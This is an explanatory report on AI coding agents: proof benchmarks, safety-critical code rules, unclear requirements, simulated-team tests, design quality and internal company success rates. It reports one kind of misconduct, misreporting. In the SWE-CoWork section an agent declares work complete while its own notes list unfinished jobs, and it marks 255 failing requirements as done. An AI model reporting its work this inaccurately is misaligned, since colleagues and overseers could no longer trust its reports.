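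Larger and more realistic code is harder to prove correct. Ganguly and colleagues generated new tasks from ordinary Rust programs, where a proof must also show that numbers never grow too big for the memory set aside for them. EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 sampled statements in 30 minutes each. An AI agent wrote the statements, so some of the unproved ones may be false.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole projects. It adapted 43 real software repositories to Lean and asked agents to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the projects. The specifications it failed to prove often depended on the same few missing facts about how the whole system behaved, while successful runs built a library of such facts to reuse across proofs. Agents had 90 minutes per project,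 and stronger models have come out since, so the score probably understates what agents can do now.

None of these benchmarks consists of real safety-critical code, most of which is in C or C++. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested three models with a proof tool for C, and only 31.4% of the functions the models produced passed. Safety rules can make proofs easier, however. MISRA, for instance, forbids recursion and restricts dynamic memory allocation, both of which make code harder to reason about.

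### A proof is only as good as its specification

Suppose the specification for a function that finds the largest number in a list required only that the result be zero or more. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy it, and a computer would accept the proof that it did. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to explain why "verified" can mean so little.

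A replication tested a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, which then converts it to Python. On a set of short exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so Dafny had checked only basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops. Only 1.9% referred to a separate specification. The method's instructions to the model left out such statements, so the result is a reason for caution about how people report verification, not a measure of what the model could do.

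Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which requires a link to a specification. Of the Rust programs it fully verified, 11.5% on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Incomplete specifications are the obvious explanation, though errors in translation or in the tests could account for some of the failures.

Specifications written by experts contain mistakes too. Ganguly and colleagues cite an earlier system that proved the program correct in 160 of VERINA's tasks. In 23 others, it proved that the program did not meet its specification, so either the program or the specification was wrong. Ye and colleagues found several errors in Vero the same way, after people had reviewed every specification by hand.

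Models are also worse at writing specifications than at writing code. Given a plain description of a VeriContest problem, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code 92% of the time and a correct specification 48% of the time. Competition problems are unusually clear, so turning vague requirements into a specification should be even harder.

Even a good specification covers only what its author thought to include. A proof about an engine-speed function assumes that the sensor reports the true speed. The proof may also not cover whether the code finishes in time on the car's processor. For a function that controls the brakes, finishing in time matters as much as computing the right answer.

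### Language models on car software

Studies of real safety-critical development are smaller than these benchmarks and mostly use older models. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had models write an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. They fed the results of tests, simulations and automatic code checks back to the model until the program met its requirements. Wei and Zhu built a similar loop around formal models of the software. They generated Java code along with evidence relevant to the standards, and call this a step toward certification.

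In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025), Zinovyeva and colleagues checked C++ code from several chatbots against MISRA's rules and found that none produced compliant code by default. This weakness is probably temporary, because existing tools can list many violations and an agent can then fix them.

Zinovyeva and colleagues compared three models with AUMOVIO's engineers on 822 functions from the company's production code. Their checker searched for patterns that break rules inspired by the industry's standards. In C, the engineers' code had 2.45 violations per function and the best model's had 1.22. The model's code was not necessarily safer. It tested every input for missing data, which lowered its violation count, while the engineers often left out tests that another part of the program had already made. Unneeded tests use memory and make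 the code's running time harder to predict. In C++, where the rules depended more on the company's own conventions, the engineers did better than every model. The study did not measure whether the generated code compiled or met its requirements.

Nine AUMOVIO developers also used the assistant for two weeks on their own projects. Only one said its output always followed the rules. More of them named the checker than any other feature as the one they used most, and they also ran it on code they had written themselves.

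### What agents can't do and what the rules don't allow

Some obstacles would remain even if agents wrote perfect code, because regulators also require evidence that the code is correct. EASA (2026), the European aviation safety agency, says an AI tool may not need its own approval if people or other tools fully and independently verify everything it produces. If its output isn't verified, the tool must go through qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, with more rigor required when the risk is higher. Qualifying a language model is difficult because, as EASA notes, the behavior of systems trained on data is hard to describe fully in advance and can change when someone updates the model.

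Responsibility must also stay with people. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, advises treating AI "as a tool, not a human" and assigning responsibility clearly. A manufacturer could still be sued over a defect in code that an agent wrote, so it has a reason to keep human reviewers even where no regulator requires them.

Other obstacles would remain even without regulation. Agents still write incomplete specifications, leave large proofs unfinished and know little about a company's private conventions. Testing the finished product can't make up for these weaknesses, because enough testing would take 340,000 years.

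The requirement for independent review is a rule, but it also has a technical basis. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family may miss the same defect, much as separate teams of programmers can make the same mistake. Two copies of one model are even less independent than two teams. A company that wanted to use an agent as the reviewer would need evidence that the agent's errors differed from those of the code's author.

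The rules are also changing. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on how to qualify AI tools. EASA and FAA officials have worked with industry on twenty criteria for accepting alternatives to DO-178C, so a developer may be able to meet the standard's goals by another method. The DO-333 supplement already lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs. If an agent supplied such a proof, the company could seek approval for the proof checker, which is small and deterministic, instead of qualifying the model. People would still have to approve the specification.

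## Unclear and incomplete specifications

Engineers write safety-critical software from numbered requirements, but most other software starts from much less, often a sentence in a chat or on a project board. An agent that misreads that sentence can write bug-free code for a feature nobody wants. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, lists inferring what users want among the weaknesses that still require people to step in.

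### Five gaps in one request

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to "add export to the reports page", which shows a company's monthly sales. The request could be unclear in five ways:

| Problem | In the export request | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | The manager may want a button that saves reports as files, or a way to export data from other pages to the reports page. | Reading the code and earlier requests |
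| Missing information | The request doesn't name a file format or say which columns to include. | Reading, if other pages already export files; otherwise a question |
| Conflicting demands | Sales wants customers' email addresses in the file, but the privacy team forbids it. | A decision by someone with authority over both |
| Knowledge held by other people | An accountant knows that the accounting program rejects files with more than 10,000 rows. | A question to the accountant |
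| Wishes formed on seeing the result | After opening the first file, the manager realizes that a weekly email would be more useful. | A trial version |

Better reading would help most with ambiguous wording. If customers have been asking for spreadsheets, the manager almost certainly wants a download button. It can also fill in some missing information. If the company's other pages export CSV files, a format that any spreadsheet program can open, the reports page probably should too.

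An agent can learn by reading that sales and the privacy team disagree, but it has no authority to overrule either of them. The row limit is harder to discover. The manager has never heard of it, so the agent would have to work out that the accountants will use the file and then ask one of them. If someone had written the limit down, the agent could find it by searching instead. Asking questions would not reveal that the manager would prefer a weekly email, because the manager doesn't know it yet.

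Writing the specification in formal logic would remove the ambiguous wording, but someone would still have to find the accountant. The manager probably also expects code that other programmers can maintain but doesn't think to mention it.

### Whether to ask or guess

Questions take up people's time, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. It should ask when

p × R > A

where p is the chance that its best guess is wrong, R the cost of redoing the work and A the cost of asking. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the manager wants a different file format, a wrong guess takes five hours to put right, and a question takes up 15 minutes. Guessing then costs 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 hours on average, six times as much as the 0.25 hours for asking. The agent should guess only if the chance of error is below 0.25/5, or 5%.

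The formula assumes that the answer removes any chance of error. Otherwise, p should be the amount by which the answer reduces that chance. A question that lowers it from 30% to 28% saves only 0.1 hours on average, so it isn't worth asking.

Small doubts also add up. If an agent has to guess ten details and each guess has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is about 40%. Asking about any one of these details is exactly at the break-even point, but one message about all ten disrupts the user less than ten separate questions, so the agent should send it.

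The rework takes five hours if a person does it. If an agent does it for a few dollars, the main loss from a wrong guess is the time the manager spends noticing the mistake and explaining it. If that takes half an hour, guessing loses 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 hours on average, which is less than asking takes. This holds only for mistakes that people notice quickly. If the exported file silently leaves out refunds, nobody may notice until the company has filed its accounts, and the code will then be the smallest part of what needs fixing.

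An agent could also build several versions and let the manager choose, but three file formats, two sets of columns and two layouts make 12 versions. If the manager needs 10 minutes to judge each one, comparing them takes two hours, eight times as long as answering the question. Comparing two versions takes 20 minutes, and can be the best approach when the manager can't describe what they want until they see it. Extra versions don't help when the agent is missing a fact. If the agent doesn't know about the 10,000-row limit, all 12 versions will probably exceed it.

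### Ambiguous wording

When Al-Haque and Johnson predicted which tasks the open model Qwen would solve, wording mattered mainly in tasks of middling difficulty. Three features of grammar came up most often there as important influences:

- **Pronouns.** In "save the report with the chart when it is ready", "it" could be the report or the chart.
- **Chains of "and" or "or".** "New customers and orders" may or may not include old orders.
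- **Phrases that could belong to more than one word.** "The error in the export for managers" could be an error that only managers see, or an error in an export meant for managers.

The strongest wording feature typically had only 40% as much influence as the strongest feature of the code change or the project in tasks of middling difficulty, 21% in the easiest tasks, and 11% in the hardest. This is probably because the size and spread of the change nearly determine the outcome of very easy and very hard tasks, so wording can make a difference only when an agent could either succeed or fail. If so, rewriting a vague sentence could help agents complete some borderline tasks, but few that need scattered changes in a large project.

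Al-Haque and Johnson did not test this by rewriting requests and rerunning the agent. Counting grammatical features is also an imperfect way to detect ambiguity, because a sentence full of pronouns can be clear in context.

### Asking the person who made the request

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, ran an early experiment on missing information. They took the 500 bug reports and feature requests in SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a vague summary of each, mostly by removing code samples and error messages. Agents then worked under three conditions:

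1. **Full:** the agent received the original report.
2. **Hidden:** it received only the summary and could not ask questions.
3. **Interaction:** it received the summary and had to question a simulated user.

GPT-4o also simulated the user. It had the original report and a list of the files that needed changes, and it answered the agent's questions using only those. If they didn't contain the answer, it replied that it didn't have the information.

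Asking questions raised the number of solved tasks by up to 74% relative to the hidden condition. With that gain, a model that solved 20 of 100 vague tasks without asking questions would solve about 35 by asking them. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model at using the answers, solved 89% as many tasks as it did with the original reports. The figure was about 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

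The models almost never asked questions unless instructed to. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either the original report or the summary and made questions optional. The neutral instructions allowed the agent to ask if anything was unclear, while the strongest described asking as critical to success.

| Model | Incomplete requests it failed to ask about: neutral / strongest | Complete requests it asked about anyway: neutral / strongest |
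|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 18% | 8% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 10% | 0% / 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 6% | 46% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

Qwen never asked, while Llama asked about nearly everything when pushed. With the figures from the export example, asking about everything wastes less time than never asking. Suppose a company sends an agent 100 requests, half of them incomplete. Each question takes 0.25 hours and fully resolves the problem, while each incomplete request that the agent doesn't ask about wastes 1.5 hours on average. The company would lose 75 hours with an agent that never asks and 25 with one that always asks. With an agent that asks at Claude Sonnet 4's rates, it would lose about 41 hours under neutral instructions and 24 under the strongest. Better judgment would help, since an agent that asked only when necessary would reduce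 the loss to 12.5 hours, but always asking already achieves most of that saving.

The models also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code first, then asked an average of four questions about how the software should behave. Qwen asked six when it was required to ask, but got only slightly more information. It also tended to search for files whose location the user had just given. DeepSeek asked about details of the code that the user could not have known.

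The tasks are public, and Qwen sometimes filled gaps in the summaries from its own knowledge. This would have raised its score in the hidden condition, so in this respect the experiment probably understates the value of asking. The test was also easier than real work because the simulated user was always available and cooperative, and a single conversation could supply everything the agent needed. However, real vague reports tend to contain more technical detail than the summaries did.

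The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a successor to the study, measures how much different types of information improve an agent's chance of success, then uses the results to train models to ask more useful questions. It covers only a single round of questions, so it doesn't address what an agent should do when an answer raises a new problem.

### Requirements that change during the work

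People often explain what they want a little at a time. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Titov, 2026) examined 4,782 sessions in which professional developers used agents in JetBrains programming tools. In a third of the sessions, the user sent at least three messages. In these longer sessions, developers switched between asking about the code, planning, reviewing, refactoring and running programs.

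Titov also split 700 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro into steps. Working through the steps in order roughly doubled the agent's cost but did not consistently change how many tasks it solved. This suggests that receiving a request in pieces mainly raises the cost. A user who changes their mind creates a different problem, because the agent may already have built on instructions that are now wrong.

*SWE-DIVE* (2026) tested agents with simulated users who had different personalities. Agents broke working code more often when users gave open-ended requirements or changed them. The evaluation covered only 11 tasks, too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

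Such work is also hard to score fairly, because two programmers can meet a vague requirement in different ways. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected good solutions for not using a function name that nobody had mentioned. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a safeguard in which one agent writes the tests and another writes the reference solution. Both work from the same approved description, but neither can see the other's code, so the tests are less likely to depend on accidental features of one solution.

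Agents that take over a project have to work out which old instructions still apply. Suppose the sales manager first asks for CSV files without email addresses, and later asks for PDFs instead. PDF replaces CSV, but the ban on email addresses still applies. *Take It From Here* (2026) tested six agent configurations on 37 tasks of this kind in existing projects. None produced a fully correct set of updated requirements, and some updates dropped constraints that were still valid. Even when agents worked from updated requirements, they fully completed only 8% of the tasks on average, compared with 5% in another condition. Their programs usually still ran and passed the old tests, but the new work passed its tests only 9% of the time.

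### A simulated software company

Inside a company, the information an agent needs may be spread across many people and documents. *SlackBench* (2026) tests whether agents can answer questions using a team's chats, documents and code, some of which are out of date or contradict one another. Agents often failed to check their conclusions against all the evidence or to notice when a question had a false premise, such as asking why the export button is slow on a page that has no export button.

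*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which agents also have to write the software. It has 101 development assignments, each in a different real open-source project, across 11 programming languages. Each assignment places the agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who have different responsibilities and know different things. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra plays all 26.

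In *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent gets a handoff note of about 200 words, a project board, documents, old chats and records of past code changes. The requirements for an assignment are spread across six colleagues on average. The agent has eight hours to collect the requirements, write and test the code, and leave a note on what it has done.

The records are deliberately unreliable. Some documents describe plans the company has since rejected, and others contradict the chats, according to Antipov (2026) in *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны*. Colleagues may know only part of the answer, send the agent to someone else or delay replying. To complete an assignment, the agent must meet every requirement without breaking anything that already works.

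Lei and colleagues tested 11 models. They then retested two of them with a complete list of requirements at the start, so the agents didn't have to ask anyone or search the records.

| Model | Tests of new features passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with all requirements | about 79% | 8 of 101 |
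| Seed Evolving, with all requirements | about 55% | 1 of 101 |

No other model completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues almost no messages and learned only about 2% of the requirements they held.

Claude Opus 5.5 was much better at asking questions. It took 93% of its first questions to the right person, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it followed up poorly. Colleagues asked it to wait on 450 occasions, and on 153 of them it never returned to the question, although it often had hours left.

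Opus also lost track of its work, stopping in 49 runs while part of the assignment was unfinished. In one project, it declared the work complete while its own notes still listed eight unfinished jobs. These findings about Opus's behavior rely partly on GPT-6 Astra's classification of Opus's actions, so the counts may contain errors. The test scores do not depend on that classification.

### Why agents completed so few assignments

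The gap between passing 63% of the tests and completing under 8% of the assignments could come from unclear requirements, all-or-nothing scoring, or both. The second run, with all the requirements supplied, helps separate these causes.

GPT-6 Astra failed 37% of the tests without the list and about 21% with it. Missing, scattered and conflicting requirements therefore account for roughly 16 of those 37 percentage points, or 43% of the failures, though part of the gain may come from time saved on searching and asking. Claude Opus 5.5's records suggest a similar share. Lei and colleagues could trace some of the failed tests to a requirement, and in 56% of these the agent knew the requirement but still failed. The remaining 44% had other causes, mainly requirements the agent never learned.

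The strict scoring can explain why the agent passed most of the tests but completed so few assignments. Suppose every assignment had six independent parts, and the agent had a 63% chance of getting each one right. It would get all six right, and so complete the assignment, about 6% of the time (0.63⁶), which is close to the real result.

But the same calculation predicts that a 79% chance of getting each part right would raise completions to 24%, or about 25 of the 101 assignments, and the actual number stayed at eight. With so few completions, chance could hide a small improvement but probably not a tripling, so the failures must cluster. Most assignments apparently contain at least one part that the agent gets wrong even when given the requirement, so supplying the missing requirements fixes other parts without completing the assignment.

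The size of the assignments may be one reason. The model solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files on average, over 25 times the number of lines changed by the human solutions in SWE-Bench Pro. An agent has many chances to make a mistake in a job that large, and a lot to check.

Two other benchmarks also suggest that neither strict scoring nor simulated colleagues are enough to push scores this low. Stripe tested agents on connecting software to its payment system. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the average score was 78.1%, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's score with the full requirements, but 29.4% of the runs passed every check.

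*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour workdays, each with 15 colleagues. An agent succeeds on a day only if it meets all of its responsibilities and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon on 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The results are only loosely comparable with SWE-CoWork's, because the models differ, the work is general office work, and a company handbook sets out the procedures. Still, the leading models can often coordinate a full day's work with colleagues when they don't also have to write thousands of lines of code.

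Unclear requirements were thus a large cause of failed tests in SWE-CoWork, but clarifying them did not lead agents to complete more assignments. To complete an assignment, an agent has to learn every requirement and implement all of them correctly.

Real teams can accept partial work, since a person can finish an assignment that is four-fifths done. This saves the most time if the agent accurately reports what is left. Claude Opus 5.5 marked 826 requirements as done in its final notes, but 255 of them failed their tests. A colleague taking over would have to check all 826 to find those 255.

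## Software design and maintenance, where tests say little

An agent can meet every requirement it is given and still produce software that is hard to change. Engineers judge a design partly by how much work later changes will take, and today's tests cannot measure that.

### Choices that are costly to reverse

Software architecture consists of the design choices that are hard to reverse, such as how to divide a program into modules (largely self-contained parts), which database to use and how to store the data. The color of a button isn't architecture, because a programmer can change it in a minute.

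Suppose an agent builds an online shop that has to save each customer's address and print it on a parcel label. One design stores the address as a single piece of text. Another stores the street, city, postcode and country separately. The tests save an address and check the printed label, so both designs pass. The owner then asks for three changes, which might take this long:

| Work | Single piece of text | Separate fields |
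|---|---|---|
| First version | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Charge for shipping by country | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| Sort parcels by postcode | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Total the sales in each city | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| **Total** | **34 hours** | **10 hours** |

If an address is stored as a single piece of text, the program has to work out the country from what the customer typed, and many customers left the country out. Postcode formats differ between countries, and "Paris Road, London" contains the names of two cities. If the address is split into separate fields, the program only has to read the country field.

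Switching from a single address field to separate fields is easy on the first day, when the shop has no customers. A year later, the shop may have 200,000 addresses to split. If an agent split 97% of them correctly, 6,000 would be wrong, and the owner might not know which.

The simpler design is sometimes the better choice. If the shop never needs more than labels, that design saves two hours. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes every design decision as a compromise with "unknown future requirements". A good designer guesses which changes are likely, often using knowledge of the business that isn't in the code.

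This makes design hard to teach through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The verifier runs when the task ends, so both versions of the shop earn the same reward. Records of what happened later would help only a little, because if a change takes 12 hours, the cause may be the design, the change itself or the person who made it, and nobody builds the other version to compare. Human engineers have the same problem, but some stay with a project long enough to see how their choices affect later work. A training task could include several later changes, but each attempt would take much longer, and someone would have to write the changes in advance.

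### What maintainers reject

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to accept and have to work with the code afterwards, so their opinion of a change can reveal problems that tests miss. In August 2025, METR compared test results with its own staff's reviews of one model's work on 18 tasks. It found that work that passed the tests was not ready to be merged into the project's official code.

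In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes). Five models had written the patches for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and all but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so an agent whose patches were approved for 34% of the tasks would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the agents scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

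Finishing touches explain only part of the gap. Even when METR counted every patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the agents' scores were only about half their test scores.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, it broke other code in the project, or it did not properly fix the reported problem. Better tests could catch many of the last two kinds of error, so only part of the gap comes from qualities that tests cannot measure.

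The agents' mistakes became less serious over time. Maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of the newer model's failures were due only to poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because human contributors can usually revise their work after a review and the agents had only one attempt. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. In the agents' favor, however, METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply.

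METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found only one where good work had failed the tests. OpenAI found more such errors among the tasks that models often failed. It explains that projects write these tests to check one specific change, not every valid solution. If METR's small check missed many such errors, the true gap is narrower.

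It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The agents' scores from maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than their test scores. But when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4 points a year, well within the margin of error. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

The human patches for these tasks changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in METR's earlier study. A fix that small rarely affects a project's architecture, so the 2026 study mainly measured how well agents work within a design that other people chose.

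### Agents that extend their own code

SlopCodeBench tests how well agents extend code they designed themselves. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. The agent writes a program from scratch in the first stage and adds features to it in each later one. It starts each stage without its earlier conversation, so the code is its only record of earlier work. It receives a description of what the program must do but never sees the tests.

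One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python's rules into the search function has to rework that function each time a stage adds languages, while an agent that keeps each language's rules in a separate component can mostly just add components.

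Orlanski and colleagues measured code quality in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they gave each function a "mass":

mass = C × √L

where L is the number of lines and C the number of independent paths through the function, which rises with every "if" and every loop. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than 10 paths. Suppose one function has 12 paths and 36 lines, and two others have 4 paths and 9 lines each. Their masses are 72, 12 and 12, so erosion is 72/96, or 75%.

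None of the 15 models completed any of the problems. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. This standard is strict because tests from earlier stages still apply, so one early mistake can cause a model to fail every later stage. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of the stages, and the tests of the main features at 66.8%.

The code usually got worse as it grew. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with at least 10 paths rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agent wrote nearly identical code to recognize each of the seven options a user could type, instead of writing it once and reusing it.

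Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects, and tried giving agents a list of bad habits to avoid:

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 34% | 19% | n/a |
| Agents, on average | 68% | 44% | n/a |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 48% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 32% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, with the list of bad habits | 21% | 21% | 9.2% |

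Agents' code was about twice as eroded and verbose as the open-source code. Erosion also rose about five times as fast per step, but that comparison is weak because each agent step adds a new feature to a young program, while the human steps run between randomly chosen points in a project's often long history. Newer models did not always write cleaner code. Erosion fell from 64% with GPT-5.3 Codex to 49% with GPT-5.5, but rose from 70% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% with Opus 4.7.

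The list of bad habits brought GPT-5.5's erosion below the open-source average, so agents can write much cleaner code than they do by default. The code started out cleaner, but in most cases it still deteriorated from stage to stage.

GPT-5.5 wrote cleaner code with the list but passed fewer stages, 18 compared with 29 without it. Chance may explain part of that drop, but if clean code made later changes much easier, the number should have risen. Perhaps eight stages are too few for the benefits to appear. The measures may also miss what makes code easy to change. An agent could reduce erosion to zero by splitting up every complicated function, without dividing the program into better modules. The two versions of the online shop could get the same scores for erosion and verbosity even though one is much harder to change.

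Agents had more trouble in later stages. They passed the main features' tests in 64.6% of first stages but only 35.5% of final ones, and the average cost per stage more than doubled. The agents' designs may be part of the cause, but the later features may also be harder to build. Researchers could separate the two causes by replacing the agent's code with a clean, human-written version just before the last stage.

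Two other benchmarks from 2026, SWE-CI and EvoClaw, draw their tasks from the histories of real projects. According to Orlanski and colleagues, pass rates fell from 80% to 38% when EvoClaw chained agents' work across 98 milestones. Agents in these benchmarks start with a human design, so the results measure how errors build up more than how well agents choose an architecture. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 may do better than these scores suggest.

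### Judgment without a quick check

METR's November 2026 update included a few tasks that no program can score. In one, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. The task resembles software architecture in that a flaw in an evaluation may become obvious only after researchers have spent weeks using it. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they were worse at this than people.

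*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that none of the evaluation designs was good enough for METR to use. Yet METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's performance "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for every model a year earlier. "Borderline" may mean that a design was promising but still needed work. The ratings are more informative than the number of usable designs, which could stay at zero for years while the designs improved.

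METR can't yet estimate how fast models are improving at such work, although it estimates that the time horizon for checkable tasks doubles about every four months. There are few judgment tasks, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Neither task involves designing software, so the results are only indirect evidence about architecture, but they suggest that models have worse judgment than experts when feedback is slow and that the gap is narrowing.

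### Do people still need to understand the code?

Many standards of good design exist because people have to read the code. If agents do all the maintenance, those standards may matter less. A person updating 40 copies of the same rule will find it tedious and may miss one, but an agent can search for them all in seconds. It may also be able to rewrite a badly designed program from scratch. Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for under $20,000, less than many companies pay for two months of an engineer's time. Architecture consists of the choices that are hard to reverse, so if programs were easy to rewrite, fewer choices would count as architecture.

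The SlopCodeBench results give this argument some support, since cleaner code did not help GPT-5.5 pass more stages. But bad structure can hurt agents too. Al-Haque and Johnson found that a model was most likely to fail when the correct change was large and scattered, and duplicated code makes changes more scattered. If an agent had a 99% chance of updating each of the 40 copies correctly, it would still get at least one wrong about a third of the time.

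Rewriting the code also cannot fix some mistakes. If a customer of the online shop never entered a country, new code would not recover it. Tidy formatting and familiar names mainly help human readers, so those standards could fade first. Keeping related code together and storing data in a form that later features can use would still matter even if no person ever read the code.

Ewerlöf (2026) raises a different objection in *Coding is NOT solved*: "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand." Nobody can fine or imprison an AI system, so a person has to answer for what it does. That person needs to understand the software to predict how it will behave and to repair it when the agent fails. Ewerlöf, a veteran developer who also builds AI tools, argues from experience and offers no study of software whose code people have stopped reading.

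Ewerlöf accepts that nobody needs to read the code for some personal tools, prototypes, and throwaway scripts whose results are easy to check, such as one that edits a batch of images. In finance, health care or aviation, people need to understand much more of the code because a mistake can cause financial loss or death. A program with millions of users also needs closer study, since a small fault can do a lot of damage. A program that engineers can isolate and monitor needs less.

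Ewerlöf's statement is too strong as a general rule. The head of an airline is responsible for software they could not read, and programmers rely on compilers whose output they almost never inspect. But the airline can call on engineers who know its systems, and compilers have had decades of testing. A company whose agents wrote all its code last month might have no engineers who know the code and no long record of testing.

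The disagreement is largely about what an owner has to understand. A specification and good tests could show the online shop's owner, without reading any code, that the program charges customers correctly. But they might not show that it stores each address as a single piece of text, and the owner would then discover this only when asking for shipping charges by country.

Repairs are harder to manage without someone who knows the code. A company could perhaps do without such a person if agents could fix every fault in the software they maintain. But if agents failed even once a year on a payment system, a person would have to fix the fault, and a newcomer could need weeks to learn a large program while customers could not pay.

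## Success rates by kind of work inside companies

A company's own records can show how agents perform on the work employees need done, often in private code and with vague instructions, whereas benchmarks include only tasks that their makers can score. OpenAI and Google have both published figures from such records. But employees choose which jobs to give the agents, and that choice can affect a success rate as much as the agents' ability does.

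### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI published two reports with the main title *Research acceleration* in 2026, one in September and one in November. In the September report, "researcher" means anyone in the company's research organization, including people who build its infrastructure, so a large part of the work it covers is software engineering.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research activities. The list covers six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and other jobs, analyzing results, and communicating them. In January 2026, agents produced more text for research and infrastructure code than for anything else. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the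 output.

OpenAI estimated success using an AI agent as a classifier. It grouped tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving those out could change the success rate a lot. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 had no clear outcome, the reported rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Software design often has no clear outcome until much later, so these figures are probably least informative about design.

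The classifier can also make mistakes. If it misjudged one outcome in ten, a true success rate of 80% would appear as 74%, and a true rate of 20% would appear as 26%. Random errors like these make kinds of work look more alike than they are. Errors that are more common in one kind of work could create an apparent difference where none exists.

Successes in the September report included tasks where people had helped. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 60 of 100 tasks of that length and people had helped with 35 of those 60, the unaided success rate would be only 25%.

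The same report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition while still needing frequent human intervention, and the definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed.

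### The November results

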